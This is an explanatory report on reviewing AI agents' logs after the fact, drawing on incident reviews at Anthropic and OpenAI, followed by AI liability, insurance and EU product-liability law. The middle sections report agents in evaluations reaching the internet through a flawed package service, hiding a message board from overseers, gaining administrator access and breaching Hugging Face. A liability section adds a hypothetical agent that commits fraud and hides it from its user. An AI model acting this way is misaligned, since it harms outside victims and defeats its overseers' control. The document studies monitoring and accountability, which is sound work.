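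### From a flag to a correction

Suppose the operator of the email assistant reviews its mail every night. The operator *collects* the logs from the agent, the gateway and the authorisation server, and matches the entries for each email. A program or model then *scans* the entries and flags suspicious ones. In *triage*, a reviewer decides which flagged entries show real problems and how urgent they are. If the reviewer finds a leak, they *escalate* it to someone with the authority to suspend the assistant. To *correct* the problem, the operator warns the customer, fixes the cause and searches older mail for the same fault.

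The process can fail at any of these steps, and a better scanner helps with only one. Anthropic's reviewers failed at triage when they dismissed valid warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. Anthropic has said it is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

Triage is especially difficult when violations are rare. Suppose one transcript in a million contains a serious violation. The scanner has a *recall* of 99%, meaning that it catches 99% of violations, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts. In a million transcripts, it will flag 0.99 real violations on average and about 1,000 harmless transcripts:

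0.99 / (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001

About one flag in a thousand is real. If an organisation scanned 481 million transcripts at these rates, it would have about 481,000 false flags to check. At five minutes each, that would take one person about 20 years of full-time work.

Catching more violations would barely raise the share of flags that are real. Even if a scanner caught every violation, only about one flag in a thousand would be real, because nearly all the flags come from harmless transcripts. Reducing false alarms would help much more. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million, about half the flags would be real.

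A second scan can produce a similar improvement in theory. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, only about one of the 1,000 false flags remains. But real scanners tend to share mistakes, since both can mistake an authorised security test for an attack. If the second scan wrongly confirms 10% of the false flags, the reviewer still has about 100 false flags for each real one. Reviewers also tire of false alarms, and someone who has just dismissed several hundred in a row may well dismiss the real one.

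The same scanner's flags are much more reliable when violations are more common. If one transcript in a thousand contains a violation, about half of the flags are correct.

Sampling reduces the work but is more likely to find common problems than rare ones. If reviewers read a random 5% of transcripts, they have a 95% chance of missing the only transcript that records a particular incident. If 50 transcripts share a fault, they have about a 92% chance of reading at least one of them. Sampling is therefore a sensible way to find out whether an assistant often mishandles addresses, but a poor way to look for a single break-in.

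### Harm during the delay

When a fault does harm at a steady rate, the total grows in proportion to how long it goes unfixed. An assistant that leaks one file an hour leaks 24 in a day and about 2,200 in three months. Nightly review would prevent nearly all of that harm, though it can't stop the first leak.

An intrusion can grow quickly because attackers use each new form of access to obtain more. In the Hugging Face incident, agents went from running code in one part of the company's systems to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so a nightly review might have come too late.

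Late detection also gives later agents a chance to use what earlier ones left behind. On 19 July, six days after the main intrusion into Hugging Face ended, agents running on another OpenAI model found signing keys and code that the earlier agents had left in an internal service. They used these to regain administrator access. Faster detection and cleanup would probably have stopped them from regaining access this way.

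Review helps least when the harm happens all at once and can't be undone, as with a leaked medical history. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour. A reviewer who found it the next day could have told the owners of the affected systems to change their passwords, but the code would already have run.

### Anthropic's two searches

The test incidents of 2026 also provide evidence of how well developers review their own records. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching its cybersecurity evaluations and stopped all such evaluations. It had identified three incidents by 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July.

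The search was quick once it began, but the earliest of those incidents dated from April. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism of Anthropic's routine monitoring seems fair, since another company's disclosure prompted the search.

The search covered about 141,000 transcripts of runs that Anthropic believed could have had internet access. Anthropic had used an AI agent to choose them quickly, but the agent missed a set of transcripts of other runs that also had access. Staff found this set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident. Even a perfect scanner would have missed that incident because the search didn't include those transcripts.

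Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including ordinary training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It used a simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, to select 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review more closely. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The known incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched, a far lower rate than in the example above. The 9.2 million transcripts were not all false alarms, because many runs had legitimate reasons to mention a web address. Filtering for a simple sign of access still cut the material for closer review by 98%.

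The search found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring but doesn't show what share of all incidents it would find. Anthropic already knew what those four looked like, and a different kind of incident might have left none of the signs used in the first scan. Claude also did the closer review, so it could have shared a blind spot with the Claude models whose work it was reading.

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended monitoring after the fact to most other internal use of its most capable agents, and added a monitor designed to catch incidents like these. It has also asked outside testers who work with less restricted models to monitor runs continuously and end any that go out of scope.

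Some of the checking now happens outside Anthropic. The company signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to staff and transcripts, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two parties can agree to extend it.

### OpenAI's unanswered warnings

OpenAI's monitoring did raise alerts before the Hugging Face breach, and staff investigated them. The process failed mainly at escalation.

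In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplies software packages. On 26 May they used a flaw in that service to reach the internet. At around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and also observed cases of forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, a security tool detected a *port sweep*, in which a program checks many machines for open connections. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that the agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into the network. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the evaluation.

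Heavy use by the agents brought the service down on 4 July. Another alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it knew about and rebuilt it. The rebuild erased the message board, but the people leading the response did not know that the board existed or what it meant. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

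People at OpenAI had noticed the most important signs in May and June, but the leaders handling the July response did not know about them. The responders repaired a compromised service, which is a reasonable response to an ordinary security incident. But the repairs did not address the agents' tendency to look for ways out, and the agents found another flaw.

The next alert came on 19 July, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach. OpenAI did not immediately connect the alert to the breach. The following day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its records. As with the three email logs, the companies found the connection by comparing evidence.

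OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitors for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. These evaluations had lacked such monitors. OpenAI also now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity.

The most severe alerts now page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

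This default is sensible for activity that can cause severe harm, but it works only if false alarms are rare. Staff who interrupt valuable work for false alarms many times a week will soon look for reasons to dismiss the alerts. The rule also allows up to an hour between the first sign and a pause, which is about as long as the Mythos 5 package was online.

OpenAI invited METR to examine part of the incident, and METR spent six days at OpenAI's premises doing so. It had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 very long transcripts. To read them, it used roughly $400,000 in free model credits and relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The data was missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, but METR says no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions,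 apart from exceptions noted in its report.

The investigation explained more precisely why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Many had already worked out the answers they needed to submit, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. An alert about unusual network traffic could not have revealed that motive.

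### Patterns across many records

Reviewers need many cases to detect that the shop assistant delays refunds for customers who write clumsy English. Suppose refund times typically vary by about three days between customers. If a reviewer compares ten clumsy requests with ten fluent ones, a gap of a day could easily be chance. With 1,000 requests in each group, chance would typically produce a gap of only about three hours, so a gap of a full day would be very unlikely to be chance.

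The delay might still have an innocent cause. For example, customers who write clumsy English may be more likely to use foreign bank accounts, and payments to those may take longer. The reviewer can check this only if the log includes the type of account.

Developers use similar comparisons to find organised misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one investigation, Anthropic found several groups of criminals who seemed unconnected and used their own tools. It compared their methods and aims and concluded that they belonged to the same overall operation, with suspected ties to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment.

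One member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Legitimate security researchers run searches like this too, so there would be little reason for a filter that checks single requests to block it. Investigators could see that the results contributed to later break-ins.

Stolen access keys make the identity recorded in logs less reliable. In one incident, attackers stole keys for AI services from a victim's software suppliers and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Records of that activity would point first to the key's rightful owner. Investigators need other clues, such as a sudden change in what the account does, to find out who is using it.

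Many of these operations did serious damage before Anthropic stopped them. The criminals took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, and in another breach they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. The review probably helps potential later victims most, because Anthropic used the findings to strengthen its safeguards and shared some of the findings with authorities and other companies. Anthropic describes the cases as its most notable ones rather than typical misuse. It also can't count the operations it never noticed, so the report doesn't give the share that went undetected.

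### New questions for old records

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adjusted its monitors to detect the kinds of behaviour it had just learned about and ran them on records of past training and evaluation. The investigation found that agents first wrote a file to the package service on 20 April, almost twelve weeks before the breach.

Searching old records again helps with unfamiliar inputs. If an operator learns that its scanner can't read handwritten forms, it can buy one that reads handwriting, then search every stored photograph again. But someone has to notice the weakness first, and the scanner won't flag what it can't read. Operators often learn of the weakness from a customer's complaint or another company's disclosure.

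When the meaning of a rule or situation has changed, the reviewer needs to know what was true on the day. If the log contains only today's approved list, a reviewer may wrongly condemn emails sent to the supplier before it was sold. Zhao and colleagues therefore require any claim about an agent's conduct to name the version of the policy it refers to.

An adversary can study what reviewers look for and change those features to avoid detection. Anthropic found a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malicious software. When one did, the agents rebuilt the software until it went undetected. A search for the old version would not find the new one. The group's interests may be harder to disguise. Many of its targets had connections to Ukraine or military drones, and investigators can search for that pattern too.

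Review after the fact depends on the records still existing. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argued early on for keeping agents' logs for long periods, because some harms are delayed or spread thinly across many people. It also acknowledged that more detailed logs cost more and intrude further on privacy. The fourth Anthropic incident took place in January and came to light in August. A company that deleted its transcripts after six months would probably have lost the evidence before anyone looked for it.

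## How the prospect of liability changes precautions

Good records can help an injured person identify the firm responsible, and the law may then make that firm pay. The prospect of paying can affect an AI system only through the precautions its developer or deployer takes.

### Grounds for liability

Under *negligence*, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. Following common practice doesn't always meet that standard. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court found a breach of duty after comparing the cost of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo. An AI developer could likewise be negligent for leaving out a cheap safeguard that its competitors also leave out.

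Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that American law applies this rule mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

A *product defect* can be a departure from the product's intended design, an unreasonably dangerous design, or the lack of an important warning. Disputes over AI agents would often be about whether a safer design was feasible. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) reports that American courts have typically treated software as a service, which makes product rules harder to apply.

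### What the firm expects to pay

Economists usually start with two costs, the cost of taking care and the harm that still happens. If *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm an accident would do, society wants to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

If a developer spends $2 million on better containment and this cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 2%, expected harm falls from $5 million to $2 million. Society avoids $3 million in expected harm at a cost of $2 million, so the developer should spend the money.

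The developer counts only the harm it expects to pay for. If *q* is the chance that it has to pay after an accident and *y* is the value of its assets, then under strict liability it minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

A firm that always pays in full saves $3 million by buying the containment, so it buys it. A firm that has to pay only half the time would save $1.5 million, so it doesn't. A firm with $40 million in assets doesn't buy it either, because it can't lose more than $40 million and would save only 3% of that, or $1.2 million. Economists call this last case the *judgment-proof problem*. It can affect large companies too, if the possible harm is large enough.

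Negligence can work better here because taking enough care removes the whole liability. Suppose the law clearly requires the containment. A firm that skips it expects to pay up to $5 million in damages, and a firm that buys it pays none. The firm that pays damages half the time now saves $2.5 million by buying the containment, which is enough to make it do so. The firm with $40 million saves exactly $2 million, so it could choose either option.

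But under negligence, victims still bear the remaining $2 million of expected harm. If deploying the system earns the firm $1 million after the cost of containment, the firm will deploy it, even though the expected harm is twice the profit. Under strict liability, a firm that could pay in full would keep the system off the market or find a safer way to use it.

Courts can make up for a low chance of payment by raising damages. If a firm pays only half the time, doubling the damages restores its incentive. Raising damages doesn't change the incentive of a firm that has already run out of money. Shavell discusses several other remedies, including a tax equal to the expected harm. The firm with $40 million could afford a tax of $5 million without the containment or $2 million with it, and would buy the containment to save $3 million in tax. However, the government would have to know the risk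 in each case, and nobody can yet estimate most AI risks that precisely.

Another remedy is to make a richer party liable as well. If a small shop runs an agent on a large developer's model, the developer has more to lose and more control over how the model behaves. But victims then have more parties to sue, which raises legal costs.

### Liability compared with safety rules

A government can also require precautions directly. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, compares the two approaches using four tests:

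- **Knowledge.** Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which works well if the firm understands the risk better than a regulator does.
- **Ability to pay.** Safety rules become more attractive when the harm could exceed the firm's assets.
- **Chance of a suit.** They also become more attractive when victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because they can't trace the harm or each of them has lost too little.
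- **Administrative cost.** Courts act only after harm has happened, while regulators have to check firms that may never cause any. But lawsuits are expensive. In his later survey, Shavell cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

These tests often favour using both regulation and liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives a worked example with firms that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The regulator can't tell which firms are more dangerous, so it must set one minimum level of spending on precautions for all of them. If it relies on that rule alone, the best minimum is $86.12.

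| Each firm's assets and chance of being sued | Better method if used alone | Best minimum with both | Firms that spend only the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 and 50% | Safety rule | $86.12 | All |

In the first two cases, the threat of liability makes the more dangerous firms spend more than the minimum. The regulator can therefore lower the minimum and avoid burdening the safest firms. In the third case, liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the minimum, so it adds nothing.

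Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They assume that firms can pay and that victims sue, but that firms don't know how much care a court will demand.

A little uncertainty about how a court would rule can lead to too much care. Suppose the developer has bought the $2 million containment but sees a 30% chance that a court would still find it negligent. Its expected liability is 30% of the remaining $2 million in expected harm, or $600,000. It would therefore pay $500,000 for extra measures that removed this legal risk, even if they cut the chance of an accident only from 2% to 1.8%. That reduction is worth $200,000 to society.

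Great uncertainty can instead lead developers to take too little care. If a developer has an even chance of being found liable whatever it does, the containment saves only $1.5 million, and the developer won't buy it. A clear minimum standard helps in this case but makes matters worse if firms already take too much care. Kolstad and colleagues find that the best minimum is generally below the ideal level of care, because liability pushes firms above the minimum. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, later found that the argument needed one more mild assumption.

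Kolstad and colleagues cite genetic engineering as a new technology for which the required level of care was very uncertain. Courts have had little chance to settle what reasonable care means for AI agents, so the case for a minimum standard seems fairly strong for them too.

### The tests applied to AI failures

Liability works well for many honest errors. If the assistant confuses two customers named Martin and sends one the other's bank details, the operator knows better than a regulator how its customer records work, the victim can trace the harm, and the operator can probably pay. Small losses are an exception because few people would go to court over them. For example, Haykel describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission.

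When victims don't bring small claims, more harm can result than the size of the claims suggests. Shavell gives an example in which a victim will certainly lose $100 unless the injurer spends $1 on a precaution that would almost always prevent the loss. If suing costs the victim $200, the victim won't sue, so the injurer won't spend the dollar.

When planted instructions cause an assistant to leak information, it can be unclear whom to sue. The attacker may be untraceable, and the leak may have depended on the model, the harness and the permissions the operator chose. The operator knows whether the assistant needs to email strangers, so liability gives the operator a useful reason to restrict that access. However, proving which party should have done more could be expensive, especially without good logs.

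When a user misuses an AI system, victims often can't recover much from that user. They may seek compensation from the developer instead, but the damage from a large cyberattack could exceed the developer's assets. Governments may also know more than the developer about attackers' plans. Both are reasons for safety rules covering the most dangerous capabilities.

When an agent pursues its task by forbidden means, the developer knows best how training may have encouraged it. Victims may not notice an intrusion, as happened in some of Anthropic's test incidents, and so may never sue. A developer that could keep such incidents quiet would have little liability to fear, so the deterrent effect of liability depends on disclosure.

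Diffuse harm fails the third test most clearly. No customer will sue over a refund that arrives a day late, and most will never learn that others got theirs sooner. A regulator that can inspect thousands of refunds at once has better information than any one customer, and an audit costs far less than thousands of lawsuits.

### The case for relying on liability

Gabriel Weil, who helped design a liability bill in Rhode Island, argues in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that liability should be the backbone of AI policy. He gives the example of an agent told to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send fraudulent emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user, who has done nothing wrong. To win a negligence claim against the developer, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution and prove that it would have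 prevented the theft, which they may not be able to do.

Weil would make the developer pay for harm caused by an AI system if the same conduct by a human would be unlawful and neither the user nor any firm that modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. He argues that the negligence test is too narrow. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether an AI company used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all. Strict liability would make the company consider whether to build it.

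He also stresses harm to outsiders. Dissatisfied users can switch to a competitor, but the victims of the fraudulent emails were never customers, so they have no such leverage.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, objects that norms for AI are still forming and that judges lack the expertise to apply liability consistently. Weil replies that disagreement about AI risk is a reason to prefer liability, because liability doesn't require legislators to agree on the size of a risk before anyone is hurt. He also proposes that courts judge the AI's conduct by existing standards for people, which are much more settled than those for training a model.

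This answers the objection about norms fairly well, but disagreement about risk still affects which precautions a firm takes. If the developer in the earlier example believes the risk is a tenth of its true size, it expects the containment to save $300,000 instead of $3 million, and doesn't buy it. Safety rules may help here, based on Shavell's model, if the regulator knows about a danger that firms underestimate.

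Unclear causation is a harder problem. Courts traditionally make a defendant pay only if the chance that it caused the harm is above 50%. Suppose there is a 40% chance that stolen credentials came from one developer's agent. If cases like this keep arising, the developer never pays and has no reason to improve. Some courts have instead used *proportional liability*, which would make the developer pay 40% of the damage each time. That can restore the right incentive, but the court has to estimate the percentage, and Kierans and colleagues warn that developers' secrecy makes responsibility difficult to establish.

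Critics also worry that liability will discourage useful products. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, show how this can happen when courts make mistakes. Unpredictable verdicts put even careful firms at risk and may keep some from entering the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that complying with a safety standard should sometimes reduce a firm's liability or even replace it.

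Weil thinks the worry is overstated, because a technology as promising as AI will attract investment even if developers pay for the harm it does. That is plausible for profitable companies facing accurate verdicts, but less so for a small firm that one mistaken verdict could ruin, or for a product whose benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for it. Replacing liability with a safety standard also has a drawback, because firms then have no legal reason to do more than the standard requires.

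### Evidence from medicine

Some of the best evidence on whether liability makes people more careful comes from medicine, because many American states have limited how much injured patients can recover. Most of the research is about caps on *noneconomic damages*, which are payments for pain, suffering and similar losses. If the threat of paying damages makes doctors more careful, care should get worse after a state introduces a cap.

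Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that hospitals had higher rates of preventable harm to patients after caps on damages came in. But Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps generally did not worsen patients' outcomes. Doctors often provided fewer services after a cap, which suggests that some earlier care was mainly meant to protect them from lawsuits. A hospital association funded the review, and some of the studies it covered may have been too imprecise to detect real harm.

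The review mostly counts results in each direction, so it doesn't give an average effect. One of the few studies with a clear figure, *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability*, compared surgery for shoulder fractures in states with lower and higher liability pressure. For every percentage-point increase in surgery, treatment success rose by 0.32 percentage points, but deaths rose by 0.21 points. Surgeons under less pressure may have operated on higher-risk patients. The study doesn't establish that the liability laws caused the difference.

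Changing the standard of care the law requires may matter more than changing the size of damages. Frakes and Jena (2016) studied states that stopped judging doctors by local custom and adopted national standards of care, which raised the care legally expected in areas where quality had been low. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that care improved in those areas, with no detectable change elsewhere, which is consistent with deterrence.

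Two features of medicine may explain why caps on damages have had little clear effect on patients. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* notes that patients seldom file claims for real injuries and that few of those injuries lead to payment. Most doctors also have insurance, so a larger award costs them little directly. In the earlier model, a developer that paid only a tenth of the time would save just $300,000 by spending $2 million on containment. Caps limit the size of payments that are already rare, so these studies can't show what would happen without any liability.

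The evidence from driving is no clearer. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review research, nearly a dozen attempts to measure whether liability prevents road accidents have had mixed results. Drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes because they may be hurt. An AI developer isn't physically at risk from its agent's mistakes, so liability might matter more to it, but these studies can't confirm that.

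### Insurance

An insured firm can still have a reason to take care. If the insurer can see whether the developer has bought the containment, it can charge a fair premium for full cover of $5 million without the containment and $2 million with it. Buying the containment then saves the developer $3 million, just as it would without insurance. If the insurer can't tell the difference, it charges the same premium in both cases and the incentive disappears. Insurers can limit this problem by leaving part of each loss with the customer.

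The firm with $40 million in assets has little reason to buy full cover. Without insurance or containment, it expects to lose 5% of $40 million, or $2 million. Full cover would cost it $5 million, mostly to pay for damage beyond its assets. If the law made insurance compulsory, the firm would buy the containment, because $2 million for containment plus a $2 million premium is less than the $5 million premium without containment. Compulsory insurance has this effect only if insurers can judge AI safety measures well enough to price them.

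Some insurers are preparing to exclude AI risks instead. In January 2026, an American organisation that writes standard insurance forms introduced three exclusions for generative AI. They apply to various combinations of injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, their definition of generative AI covers any model trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. This would probably include the email assistant.

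Some insurers' own exclusions go further. Dubose and Van Houten (2026) quote one in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* that excludes claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence". Under that wording, a firm might lose cover for an ordinary mistake because an employee had used AI to draft one of the letters involved.

Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that more insurers were asking state regulators in July for permission to use the standard exclusion forms, but that nobody yet knew how many would adopt them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects insurers to adopt them quickly in most types of policy, though some may charge extra for AI risks instead. The law firm Fenwick compares AI risk to cyber risk, which insurers first covered without mentioning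 it, then excluded, and later covered through separate policies.

When an insurance policy excludes a harm, a large developer has to pay for it itself, which may make it more careful. A small deployer may go bankrupt instead, leaving the victim with nothing. Both also lose an insurer that might have inspected their safeguards and charged less for better ones.

### Harms nobody listed

Liability works well for unfamiliar inputs because nobody has to list them in advance. An operator can owe damages for leaking a photographed form, just as it can for leaking a typed email. It therefore has a reason to look for weaknesses that no regulator has thought of.

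Liability gives firms less reason to take precautions against harm that is hard to foresee. Under negligence, a firm generally doesn't have to guard against dangers a reasonable firm would not have anticipated. Courts may also excuse freak accidents. Shavell's example is a dog that drinks nitroglycerin left at a mining site and then explodes, injuring people nearby. He points out that excusing unforeseen harm can discourage firms from learning about their risks, and that almost any accident looks like a freak event if described in enough detail. An AI developer could always say that nobody had predicted the exact sequence of commands its agent would run.

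If the meaning of the rule or situation changes, a court can consider what was true on the day the assistant acted, such as whether a competitor already owned the supplier it emailed. But the court may not decide until years later, and other operators may not know until then how quickly they have to update their assistants.

This delay is more serious when attackers adapt. They can change a method within hours, so a judgment about last year's attack is little help in choosing a filter to stop today's. The prospect of paying damages can still make a developer keep looking for new attacks, provided that the law holds it responsible for what outsiders do with its system. Kierans and colleagues point to nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if they failed to provide adequate security.

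Nuclear power also illustrates the problem of harm too large to pay for. A 1957 American law caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Victims can get that money quickly, but the damage could far exceed it. A comparable AI disaster would leave victims with uncompensated losses. A developer that expected to lose everything in a $50 billion disaster would have no additional financial reason to prevent a $500 billion one.

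## Liability and reporting law in Europe and the United States

How much a developer expects to pay also depends on which laws are in force when the harm happens. In Europe, new rules on compensation for defective software take effect in December 2026, about a year before most of the rules requiring AI systems to keep logs. American courts are applying older product law to chatbots while Congress considers bills written for AI.

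### The order of the European rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches many of its heaviest duties to *high-risk* systems, including certain ones used in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A program that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but an ordinary email assistant probably wouldn't.

A high-risk system has to record events automatically, and its provider has to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The provider also has to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died.

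Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them when it came into force six days earlier. Its preamble explains that technical standards and national supervision were running late, which made compliance harder than expected. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The duty to report incidents also depends on the high-risk category, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

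*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* obliges the Commission to write the requirements on logs and incidents into the separate law on machinery, to apply by August 2028. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had their own duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

The amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider can break the ban without intending such output if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The preamble lists refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. Under the preamble, providers should also correct the system when people get around its safeguards, so a filter that worked at launch may not be enough later.

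The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, sets the rules on compensation. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products, explicitly including software. It covers products that first reach the EU market or enter commercial use after 8 December 2026. The original text covered products only after 9 December, and the old directive covers only those marketed before that day, so neither applied to products marketed on 9 December itself. An official correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

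An assistant launched in October 2026 therefore stays under the old rules, at least initially. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Jones Day, notes that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. Many assistants change every few weeks, so courts will have to decide which updates are substantial enough to do this.

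A directive needs national legislation to take effect. Jones Day found that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its law, while ten other countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, had published drafts. Member states have until 9 December. If a country misses that deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company.

### A claim from start to finish

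Suppose someone asks an assistant to free up space on a home computer, and it permanently deletes ten years of family photographs. To win compensation under the directive, the owner has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them.

The directive covers only certain kinds of damage. These include death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work. The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes, which would include the photographs. The owner can recover resulting financial losses, such as the bill for trying to restore the files. Compensation for distress depends on national law.

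Many failures that worry operators of agents fall outside this list. An assistant that emails a patient's medical history to a stranger hasn't destroyed or corrupted the data, so the patient has no claim under the directive unless the leak causes a recognised injury. The patient may still have a claim under data protection law, which the directive leaves intact. A payment to the wrong account is a purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover either. Companies can't claim under the directive at all, because it protects only natural persons.

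A product has a *defect* if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, connections to other products and any ability to keep learning after release. The owner of the photographs might argue that an assistant should always ask before deleting files permanently. If the developer later released a version that does ask, that would not by itself prove that the first version was defective.

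The owner will probably need the developer's records to find out what went wrong. If the owner shows enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could matter a great deal if it would otherwise be a transcript thousands of pages long.

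Several presumptions can then help the owner. The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If the owner has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

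For complex systems, the court also presumes a defect or causal link if the owner shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulty proving it after disclosure. The owner should therefore not have to explain how billions of weights produced one deletion command. The presumption helps less when the evidence points only weakly to a particular developer. In the earlier example of a 40% chance that one developer's agent had stolen the credentials, the victim would probably still struggle to show that the link was likely.

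The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. Jones Day reports that Sweden nevertheless interprets them as reversing the burden of proof in practice. It also reports that Sweden's draft requires disclosure before a claimant can rely on excessive difficulty, while Finland's doesn't require a prior request. The directive doesn't define terms such as "obvious malfunction", so similar claims may succeed in one country and fail in another.

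### Attackers, updates and missing logs

Suppose instead the assistant deleted the photographs because an attacker had hidden a command in an email. The directive doesn't let the developer pay less on the grounds that a third party contributed to the damage. The owner still has to prove the assistant was defective but doesn't have to find the attacker. This makes the directive unusually useful to victims of planted instructions, provided they suffer a kind of damage it recognises.

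Under the directive, a developer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It can't do so if the defect came from software under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. A developer that controls its assistant's updates therefore has a reason to keep up with new attacks.

A developer may also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This *development risk* defence would be hard to use for planted instructions, because security specialists already know about that weakness, but it might succeed for a new kind of failure. Finland's draft law excludes the defence, while Germany and Sweden plan to keep it.

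If a developer has a log but withholds it after a court orders its disclosure, the court presumes that the product was defective. The disclosure duty covers only evidence the developer has, so the presumption does not apply to a log the developer never kept. A careless or cynical developer might conclude that it is safer to record very little.

That would be risky, because without a log the owner can more easily argue that proving the defect is excessively difficult, and the developer has less evidence to rebut the resulting presumption. For example, a claimant's own fault can reduce or remove the compensation, but the developer will struggle to prove that the owner confirmed the deletion if the harness never recorded the confirmation.

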